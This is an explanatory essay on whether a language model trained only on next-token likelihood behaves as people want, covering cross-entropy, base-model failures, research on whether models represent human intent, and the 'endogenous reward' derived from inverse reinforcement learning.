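# Can a language model trained only to predict text behave as people want?

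## What is a text-likelihood model, and what would count as aligned?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the first half of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products are at first trained only to do this. Their developers collect a huge amount of human writing and repeatedly adjust the model so that it gives that writing a higher probability. They then train the model as an assistant, and much of that training raises the probability of replies that people prefer or that pass some automatic check.

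A developer could stop after the first stage. Whether the resulting model would behave as people want depends on what that stage optimises, and that objective is simple enough to write in full.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

The pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or single characters. In an illustration from *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), the text opens "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the next token is "the" with probability 0.77.

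Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a longer stretch. "All the" follows the opening with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length, and the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, from an online textbook on training with human feedback, use it to define what a language model is:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

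Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $q$ is the model. So a model that predicts only one token at a time still assigns a probability to every complete text.

For each token in the training data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the loss is 0.82 for "all" and 0.26 for "the" (in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms). Because logarithms turn products into sums, lowering the total loss over a text's tokens is the same as raising the probability of the whole text, which is why this is called likelihood training. The formula doesn't refer to language or to what people want. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper, uses the same loss.

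### What a perfect score would mean

Write $p$ for the true distribution of the text, meaning how often people actually continue a given passage in a given way. The average loss, or cross-entropy, then splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The first part, $H(p)$, is the entropy of human text, which measures how unpredictable people's writing is even to someone who knows all the frequencies. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from text to model, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. It is never negative, so no model's loss can be lower than $H(p)$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. As training succeeds, the KL term shrinks and the loss falls towards the entropy of the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling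 Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts its theory from this limit.

A perfect score therefore means a perfect copy of the distribution, including its mistakes. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a common question on the web get it right, while 30% repeat a popular error. A model that copies those proportions has a loss of 0.61 nats on the choice of answer, and it can't do better, since all of that is entropy. A model that gives the right answer 99% of the time has a loss of 1.39 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by choosing between the two answers with a coin flip. This is because of the direction of the KL term, which averages over what people write, so the truthful model incurs a very large loss in the 30% of cases where it gave the actual text a probability of only 1%.

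The 70/30 split is an average over contexts, though, and a language model predicts from the context it is given. If careful writers make the error only 2% of the time, and the preceding text shows that the writer is careful, the model scores best by giving the error a 2% probability.

Real corpora contain plenty of both kinds of writer. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it described training data that included correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies. It concluded that the model, before further training, could answer a question in ways far from what the user intended.

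"What people write" here means the writing that the developer kept, so $p$ is already an edited version of human writing. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) reports that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they end up using.

The other is that nobody can directly measure how close a model is to the ideal. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated the entropy of several kinds of data by fitting curves of loss against model size and computing power and finding where they level off. This assumes that an infinitely large model with infinite data would match the distribution exactly. They found that billion-parameter models were within a few nats per image of the ideal for images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, but they could not yet get a meaningful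 estimate for language. The loss on a particular word doesn't help much either, because, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, separating the entropy from the model's shortfall would require asking humans. The small remaining gap may also matter. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had flattened out.

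### A request that gets more requests

A base model has had likelihood training on a large corpus but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Lambert calls it "a glorified autocomplete model" and gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the input "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model correctly answered George W. Bush, then went on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

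We can get something specific out of a base model by conditioning, which means fixing the earlier text (the prompt) and having the model give the distribution of what would follow it. Jurafsky and Martin show how this can amount to answering a question. Their prompt is "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then "A:". After that string one would expect "Charles" to be very likely, and after "Charles", "Darwin". Conditioning changes only the model's input text and leaves its parameters as they were.

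Without such cues, the model can continue a request instead of answering it. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its base model GPT-3 with further training on human feedback. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, compared the two on the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced only more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT wrote a sentence about people going to the moon, taking pictures and sending them back.

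Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained GPT-3's behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." That seems right, since an instruction on its own plausibly occurs in a list of exercises or essay topics, where the next line is another item.

This one sample from GPT-3 doesn't show how often a current base model would fail in the same way. OpenAI picked it to advertise the model that fixed the problem, and it has since become a stock example, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, use to teach the limits of pure next-word prediction. GPT-3 is also old, and Lambert notes that base models have become more flexible, thanks to better data mixtures and to midtraining, a last and shorter stage of likelihood training on selected text. But the failure doesn't depend on GPT-3 being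 weak, because a model with a KL divergence of zero would still continue the request with more requests as often as the corpus does.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, calls the language-modelling objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page "is different from the objective 'follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely'". The difference between the objectives is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much the resulting behaviour differs, because two objectives can favour the same output on many prompts. On the Darwin question, for example, the most likely continuation and the helpful one are the same word.

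### What counts as aligned behaviour

The person who asked about the moon landing wanted a short, true answer in words a small child knows, but said only some of this in the request. Human intent means everything a person wants from a request, including what they leave unsaid. The InstructGPT paper likewise counts following the instruction as an explicit intention and staying truthful and harmless as implicit ones. It also adopts three terms from earlier work by Askell and colleagues for what a model should be: helpful (it helps users solve their task), honest (it doesn't fabricate or mislead) and harmless (it causes no physical, psychological or social harm).

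Aligned behaviour is therefore output that serves the user's intent, is honest and avoids serious harm. This standard applies only to what the model does, not to whether it has goals or whether those goals are good. A model could meet it on every prompt anyone has tried, for reasons that would fail on the next. Because a language model draws its replies at random from a distribution, alignment is best measured as the share of replies that meet the standard over a stated set of prompts. In the 70/30 example, a perfect text model that gets the question with no other context is dishonest, or at least wrong, three times in ten.

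The parts of the definition can conflict. OpenAI acknowledged that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, since users may request harmful things. Someone also has to judge whether a model meets the definition. The InstructGPT paper says that its procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly hired labellers and OpenAI's own researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

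### What developers add to a base model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the smallest addition. People write or pick good replies to a set of prompts, and the model then goes through further likelihood training on those replies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)}\sum_{t}\log q(y^\star_t \mid x,\,y^\star_{<t})$$

with $x$ the prompt and $y^\star$ the chosen reply. Apart from the notation this is the same loss as before. What has changed is the text. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the dataset of demonstrations came to about 13,000 training prompts. The labellers had instructions to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip it if the task was very unclear. A model trained on their replies is still copying a distribution, but now it is the distribution of what careful people write when they are trying to help.

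A reward model does a different job: it scores replies. People (or, increasingly, other AI systems) compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains the reward model $r$ so that the difference in scores predicts the verdict:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning reply, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Oddly enough this is maximum likelihood again. The data whose probability goes up, however, are human judgements about text, which a web corpus does not supply in this form.

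In reward-based fine-tuning, the model generates its own replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For mathematics and code, an automatic check, such as running the program's tests, can replace the reward model. Reward-based fine-tuning is the real break with likelihood training, because the model no longer has to match the distribution of any body of text.

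### Three meanings of "without learning intent"

The claim that a text predictor never learned what people want can be about the training signal, the inside of the model, or the people who chose the text. People often switch between these meanings when they argue, so it helps to name them.

*No signal* means that nothing in training grades an output by whether anyone wanted it. A base model meets this condition because its loss only compares its predictions with the actual next token. SFT narrowly meets it too, because its loss makes the same comparison, but reward-based fine-tuning on human preferences does not.

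*No representation* means that nothing inside the model keeps track of what people want. This is an empirical claim that does not follow from the absence of a signal. No term in the loss concerns arithmetic either, yet a model can reduce its loss on "The square root of 4 is" by learning some, as Jurafsky and Martin observe. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues in *The persona selection model* that accurately predicting dialogue and fiction likewise requires simulating characters, and that it makes sense to discuss those characters' goals and beliefs. If that is right, a base model could carry a good deal of information about human intent and still answer a request with another request, because it can have that information without acting on it for the user's benefit.

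*No selection* means that nobody with the intent in mind chose the training text or the prompt. This is the strictest condition, and almost no working system meets it. SFT violates it because every demonstration was included by someone who thought it was a good reply. Filtering a web corpus for quality also violates it, though less obviously. So does a prompt that begins by telling the model it is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, or even one that ends in "A:", because someone who wanted an answer wrote it that way. Even the bare moon-landing request came from someone who wanted something. Applied strictly, the condition allows only text sampled with an empty prompt from a model trained on unfiltered text, and helpfulness doesn't apply to that text because no one has asked for anything.

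## Does predicting text require modelling what people intend?

A base model's loss doesn't refer to what anyone wants, but the text it predicts mostly comes from people who wanted something when they wrote it, such as to sell a bicycle or win an argument. If knowing the writer's goal makes the next word easier to guess, a model can lower its loss by inferring the goal, and enough training should push it to do so. Andreas (2022) makes this case in detail in *Language Models as Agent Models*. The question matters for alignment because a model that already represents what people want may need much less teaching.

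### Text as a mixture of authors

Andreas describes writing with a scheme from the philosophy of action, the belief-desire-intention model. A person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. From these they form an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance. A corpus records only the utterances, from a great many people, so a language model's target is a distribution averaged over all their hidden beliefs and aims. If $g$ is the author's goal, the probability of the next token is

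$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_g p(g\mid x_{<t})\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t},g)$$

where $p(g\mid x_{<t})$ is how probable each goal is given the text so far, and $p(x_t\mid x_{<t},g)$ is how someone with that goal would continue.

Suppose half the posts on a marketplace site come from sellers and half from buyers, and that at some point in a post the phrase "collection only" has a probability of 0.30 if the writer is a seller and 0.01 if the writer is a buyer. A model that ignores whether the writer wants to sell or buy gives the phrase a probability of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.155. When the phrase appears in a seller's post, that model's loss is 2.69 bits. A model that is 95% sure the writer is a seller gives the phrase a probability of 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.2855, for a loss of 1.81 bits. Complete certainty would reduce the loss only to 1.74 bits.

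The 95% has to come from the earlier text. By Bayes' rule, even odds become 95% once the words so far are 19 times as likely from a seller as from a buyer. "Collection only" is 30 times as likely from a seller, so one occurrence raises even odds to 97% for the rest of the post. Unjustified confidence makes predictions worse, though. If a buyer wrote the post and the phrase doesn't appear, a model that gave a seller 95% probability loses 0.48 bits, twice as much as a model that ignored the goal. Averaged over all posts, knowing the goal exactly saves 0.14 bits in predicting whether this phrase appears. That saving is small, but there is a similar one wherever sellers and buyers write differently.

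This argument doesn't show that predicting text requires modelling intent. The equation holds for any hidden variable, including the author's age or dialect, and it determines which probabilities are best but not how a program should compute them. A model could get to 0.2855 by memorising which phrases tend to follow a price, without representing the goal of selling. However, a goal affects word choice in hundreds of ways, and one internal variable that accounts for them all is probably easier to learn than hundreds of separate associations. This is a reason to expect such variables in a well-trained model, but it doesn't prove they exist.

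Andreas trained a small recurrent network to predict text from a synthetic encyclopedia with three types of simulated author in equal numbers. A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe a different set, and O-authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. The training data consisted of 10,000 documents of ten propositions, each from a single author, with no labels for who wrote what. A linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy on new documents. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of A-documents, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Training only to predict text had therefore led the network to represent the author type and use that representation to generate text.

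Real authors don't come in three kinds with fixed lists of beliefs, so the experiment shows only that this can happen. Andreas thinks the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with communicative intent, since its samples don't reflect a consistent view of its toy world.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that no amount of text can give a model the grasp of intent that Andreas is looking for. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. A corpus contains only the expressions, so on their view a model can't learn the relation from it.

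In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, because small talk only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did in similar-looking exchanges. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, and she begs for advice on making a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with anything, so it has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, generated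 "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

Bender and Koller expected the reply that a large enough corpus would solve the problem. They answered that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. This seems to be the weakest step in their argument, because it assumes that memorising is the only alternative to grounding. Andreas' network classified documents it had never seen, because it had picked up the hidden cause that produced them. The octopus also sees only two people's private chat, while a web corpus includes many accounts of bears, sticks and what frightened people hope to hear.

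GPT-2's answer is also old evidence, and a newer example comes from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published a passage that this model completed, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The passage ends with David protecting his own ambitions and giving a lukewarm reference. Anthropic chose this single sample to make a point, but it is hard to write that ending without keeping track of what both characters want.

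The argument about reference is harder to dismiss. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and neither could a model that has only ever processed text. For alignment, it matters more whether the model represents the fact that A wants working instructions immediately. It could represent this as a pattern in text without ever having seen a stick. Bender and Koller would call this a reflection of meaning, and they grant that such reflections can be useful. To that extent, the two sides disagree about the word "meaning". They also disagree about whether text contains enough information to determine what it means, which can be studied mathematically.

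### What cooperative speakers leave in the text

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that one component of meaning, entailment, can be determined from text. Sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ if $y$ is true in every possible situation where $x$ is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round.

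Their simplest version assumes speakers who choose at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences they believe. Let $w$ be a speaker's beliefs, $n(w)$ the number of sentences true according to them, and $[\![x]\!](w)$ equal to 1 if $x$ is one of those sentences and 0 if not. The probability that a text says $x$ twice exceeds the probability that it says $x$ and then $y$ by

$$p(xx)-p(xy)=\mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\frac{[\![x]\!](w)\,\bigl(1-[\![y]\!](w)\bigr)}{n(w)^2}\right]$$

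No term in this average can be negative, so the average is zero only if no possible $w$ makes $x$ true and $y$ false, meaning that $x$ entails $y$. For example, someone who has just said that John has at least two cats is as likely to add that he has at least one as to repeat the sentence. But someone who has said "at least one" might believe John has exactly one, and could then repeat the sentence but not add that he has at least two.

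Nobody talks like that, so the main theorem uses speakers closer to those described by the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative without wasting words. The probability of a text is proportional to $\exp(\alpha I - c)$, where $I$ is the information it gives a listener, $c$ is the cost of producing it and $\alpha$ sets how much information counts. With $\$$ marking the end of the text, $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

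$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Each side compares adding $y$ with stopping. The two are equal when $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it would be after itself.

The proof assumes that the model matches the distribution of text perfectly. It also assumes that all the speakers follow the Gricean rule, with costs that add up from sentence to sentence, and that the corpus gives some probability to every possible state of belief. Finally, it assumes that listeners absorb everything they hear, so that repeating something already established conveys no information.

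The first assumption is hard to meet in practice. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, would be enough for counting sentences in a corpus to work for four-word sentences. Ten-word sentences would take about $10^{17}$, ten million times as many. A language model can extrapolate beyond its counts, but the test relies on $p(yy)$, the probability of saying the same thing twice. Such repetition is so rare that a model can estimate its probability badly with little increase in loss.

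In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The test detected entailment well above chance, and generally worked better on models that predicted text better. Across saved copies of Pythia-12B from different points in its training, the signal rose sharply after about a billion tokens. But on these collections the signal had the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts. The theory holds that people avoid saying what they have already implied, but the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than that would allow.

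The reason was that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. In samples of real text, between 0.24% (Wikipedia) and 1.88% (a news collection) of sentences followed logically from the ones just before them. On a conservative estimate, Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. One reason writers repeat themselves is to explain what they have said.

The theorem weakens the claim that form cannot in principle carry meaning, at least for entailment and under its assumptions. It gives less support to the idea that models learn intent, because it assumes the speaker's goal is already known (to inform a listener briefly) and uses that goal to work out what sentences mean. When the assumed goal was slightly wrong, the test gave reversed results. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so a defender of the octopus argument could accept the proof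 and still say that nothing has connected the sentences to the world or to what anyone meant to achieve by saying them.

### Looking for intents inside the models

Researchers can also examine a trained model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as a character's belief, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as expected. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies a stricter version of this test to stories. Researchers first form a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, then swap internal states between runs and count how often the model's answer matches the predicted one.

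Andreas reports an early case in which a model was trained only to predict text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was praising or complaining, and predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. An attitude towards a product is a very simple intention, but this is good evidence that a model can learn to represent one without being trained specifically to do so, and can use that representation when it generates text.

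In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether modern models track something close to the $p(g\mid x_{<t})$ in the mixture equation. They gave sequences of 20,000 letters to six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The letters came from artificial processes with a few hidden states, where the current state determines which letters and states are likely next. The best predictor keeps a running probability for each hidden state. The researchers fitted linear probes to the models' activity late in the sequence and recovered those probabilities with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Probes fitted to shuffled targets failed.

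For two of the four families of process, the models' activity held more information about the hidden state than the correct next-letter probabilities do, which suggests that this information was not just a by-product of predicting the next letter. The team then overwrote the represented state at the last ten positions, and the predictions moved towards those that fit the inserted state. Inserting a random state did not have this effect. The results were weaker in the smallest model, and the team had selected processes that the models predict well. More importantly, a machine that emits letters has no goals, so the experiment supports the general idea that models track the hidden source of a text but leaves open whether they track human goals in the same way.

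The evidence about human beliefs is more direct but less clear-cut. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used stories in which a character holds a false belief. They probed the internal activity of two models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and could distinguish what the character believed from what was true. Shifting that activity along the directions they had found changed the models' scores on tests of reasoning about other minds.

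*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the representation of the true situation was fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes in wording. The belief representation was more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning, so results from chat models probably overstate how reliably a base model represents beliefs.

The same kind of intervention can help a model that does poorly. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 scenarios about what a character believes. Its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Activity that their probes associated with perceiving emotions also rose, while activity associated with questioning fell. They conclude that the improvement comes more from emotional understanding than from analysis. The data don't establish this,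 because steering changes many things at once and the model was still wrong more than half the time.

Researchers have studied emotions most thoroughly. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that predicting what a person writes often depends on how they feel, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and averaged the model's internal activity over each set to get a direction for that emotion. These directions respond to more than vocabulary. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, changed which directions were active.

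They then had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. So directions that came from stories about characters also changed the assistant's choices. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) likewise reports that emotion directions are consistent across languages, and that steering along them can change the emotional tone of a text even in Hindi, where steering worked least well.

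But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not a base model, and its assistant training could have created these directions or changed what they do. Anthropic notes that methods for identifying concepts in a base model's activity usually still work after the model becomes an assistant. This is indirect evidence that many of the emotion directions probably formed when the model learned to predict human text. It doesn't show that a base model would use them in the same way.

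There is less evidence about goals in the ordinary sense, such as wanting a job or wanting to deceive someone, than about attitudes, beliefs or emotions. Andreas bases his case for desires on prompts that describe the person answering as a careful expert. These prompts make a model's answers more truthful, but this change in behaviour could have several explanations. He also describes the known representations as narrow slices useful for particular tasks.

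### From representing an intent to acting on it

Even if the optimistic reading is right and a large base model represents the goals of most people it reads about, how it uses those goals depends on whose text comes next. On the marketplace site, a model that recognises a buyer becomes better at writing like one. The buyer's wishes shape an answer only when the text reaches the seller's reply, and there the model predicts what a seller would say, which may be evasive about the state of the brakes. In Anthropic's story, the model drew on Linda's goal to write a passage in which David makes sure she doesn't achieve it.

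Better inference can therefore make the output less helpful. Given only the request about the moon landing, a stronger model than GPT-3 might model someone compiling a list in more detail, and would continue the list more convincingly. The training loss measures how well the model predicts what an author would write next, which can differ from what the author would like to receive.

The interventions support the same conclusion. Setting Radford's unit to one extreme produced praise, and setting it to the other produced complaints. The training objective favoured one over the other only if it was more common in the data. A base model may represent the intents of many people, but it isn't trained to do what any of them want.

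Andreas concludes that if a model already contains the map from goals to text, building a system that pursues a particular goal would only require translating that goal into the model's internal terms. This should take far less data than teaching the map from scratch. He notes that a prompt can also make the model simulate someone with malign intentions.

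## Can a reward function be read off the likelihoods?

Andreas expected that someone would have to translate a goal into the model's internal terms. That step would be unnecessary if the model's own probabilities already measured how good a reply is. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that every model trained on next-token prediction contains such a measure, a reward function they call the endogenous reward. They argue that a developer can compute it from the model's outputs without collecting human comparisons. Their proof connects likelihood training with the much older problem of working out what people want from what they do.

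### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. For instance, it might use a taxi driver's routes to estimate how much he would pay in tolls to save a minute.

Li and colleagues apply this to text by treating writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token $y_t$, which is added to the end of the text. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so a language model is already a policy. The people who wrote the training text are the experts whose behaviour the reward has to explain.

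Behaviour alone leaves too many candidates. A reward of zero for everything makes all texts equally good, so it is consistent with whatever people write. Li and colleagues use a standard remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people are noisily rational: they choose each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{value}/\alpha)$. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how noisy they are. With $\alpha=1$ and two options, people choose the one worth 1 more about 73% of the time. The method then looks for the reward $r$ that solves

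$$\max_r\;\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)\Big]-\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,y_t)\Big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big)\right\}$$

The expectation on the left is the reward that people's writing receives. The formula subtracts from it the most that any policy $\pi$ could receive, including a bonus for randomness, the entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$. So a good candidate for $r$ is one under which it's hard to do much better than people did.

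### Maximum likelihood solves the same problem

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for writing token $a$ in state $s$ plus the most the writer can still earn afterwards, again with the bonus for randomness. The value of the state is then

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

and the best policy is a softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_Q(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha\big)$$

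Adding a token leads to exactly one next state, so the reward for that token is $r(s_t,y_t)=Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_{t+1})$. This means we can search over $Q$ instead of $r$. When we substitute it into the objective and add up the tokens of a text, the values can be regrouped so that each $Q(s_t,y_t)$ is paired with the value of its own state:

$$\max_Q\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\max_Q\;\alpha\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\log\pi_Q(y_t\mid s_t)$$

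The right-hand side is the log-likelihood of the training text, multiplied by a constant. A language model's last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With $\alpha=1$, the logits that maximise the likelihood therefore also solve the inverse problem for $Q$. Under these assumptions, a developer who trains a model to predict text has already done inverse reinforcement learning.

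The reward of a whole reply follows in one more step. Rearranging the softmax gives $Q(s_t,y_t)=\alpha\log q(y_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)$, where $q$ is the trained model. Each token's reward is then $\alpha\log q(y_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$. In the sum over the reply, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the value after the last token is zero, what remains is

$$R(x,y)=\alpha\log q(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

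*Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, and finds that the recovered reward is unique only up to "potential-based shaping". One can pick any function of the state and add to each token's reward the amount by which the function falls at that step, without changing which behaviour is best. This can move reward between the tokens of a reply, but it doesn't affect how two complete replies to the same prompt compare.

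### Between two replies, the likelier one wins

The term $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt. The difference in reward is then $\alpha$ times the difference in log-probability, so the recovered reward ranks those replies exactly as the model's likelihood does.

Suppose a user asks a question, and the model assigns a log-probability of −12 nats to a short, popular error and −45 nats to a longer, correct explanation. With $\alpha=1$, the error scores 33 higher. Given that difference, the formula that reward models use to predict people's preferences puts the chance that someone prefers the correct explanation at about five in a quadrillion.

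Length causes much of the problem, because every extra token lowers the reward. If the error has 6 tokens at 2 nats each and the explanation has 45 tokens at 1 nat each, the explanation gets a lower reward (−45 against −12), even though its tokens are more probable on average. The number of possible wordings matters too, because the reward scores each one separately. If the correct explanation had 1.6 quadrillion equally likely wordings, all at −45 nats, their total log-probability would be about −10. The model would then be about seven times as likely to give the correct explanation in some wording as to give this particular wording of the error, but the reward for each wording of the explanation would still be 33 lower than the reward for the error.

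The same holds for requests. If the most likely continuation of "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old" is another request in a list, that continuation also gets the highest reward.

Training a model to maximise only this reward would make it give the single most likely reply to every prompt. Adding an entropy bonus of the size assumed in the derivation would reproduce the original model. Li and colleagues prove that one round of reinforcement learning can reduce the errors that build up over a long reply, but they point out that a second round would achieve nothing, because the new model is already optimal for the reward extracted from it. None of these steps adds information about what people want.

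### What the theorem assumes about authors

Treating this reward as a reward for what people want depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that the experts' policy is the entropy-regularised optimum for the true reward $r^\star$. This means that, apart from random noise, the people who wrote the training text act almost as well as they could in pursuit of what we care about.

Treating writers as near-optimal is a reasonable approximation for replies that careful people wrote in order to help, but it's much less plausible for a web corpus. Suppose 70% of people answer a question correctly and 30% repeat a popular error. If all of them are near-optimal, the frequencies must reflect how good the answers are, so the reward for the correct answer is only $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ higher than the reward for the error. If the 30% wanted to be right and were mistaken, the assumption can account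 for their mistake only as random noise, which would vanish if the error had a much lower reward. A corpus also mixes authors with opposing aims, such as buyers and sellers, and the theorem treats them as one expert with one reward.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot identify the true reward. Instead, they bound how far the preferences predicted by the recovered reward can be from those implied by $r^\star$. For replies of $T$ tokens, the predicted probability that one reply beats another is off by at most $\alpha T\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in log-probability for any token in any context. At $\alpha=1$ and 200 tokens, a worst-case error of only 0.01 nats makes this bound equal to 1, which rules nothing out because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Real models surely make larger errors than that on rare tokens. So even if every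 author were near-optimal, the theorem would guarantee very little for replies of ordinary length.

### How the endogenous reward did in tests

The method may work even though the theorem's guarantee is weak, so Li and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, a collection of paired replies in which one reply is better. A reward model is right when it gives the better reply the higher score, and guessing gets 50%. The endogenous reward averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model trained explicitly on preferences and 64.6% for the best of three methods that prompt the same language model to act as a judge.

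The endogenous reward's scores varied widely by subject. It got 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. On the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, it got 49.4%, no better than chance, while asking the same model whether each reply was good got 57.8%.

These scores come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Its likelihoods therefore reflect examples or judgements of good replies that someone supplied. The high safety score, in particular, may largely come from training to give safe answers. The benchmark shows that an assistant's likelihoods can be used to judge assistant replies fairly well, but it is weak evidence that ordinary pretraining is enough.

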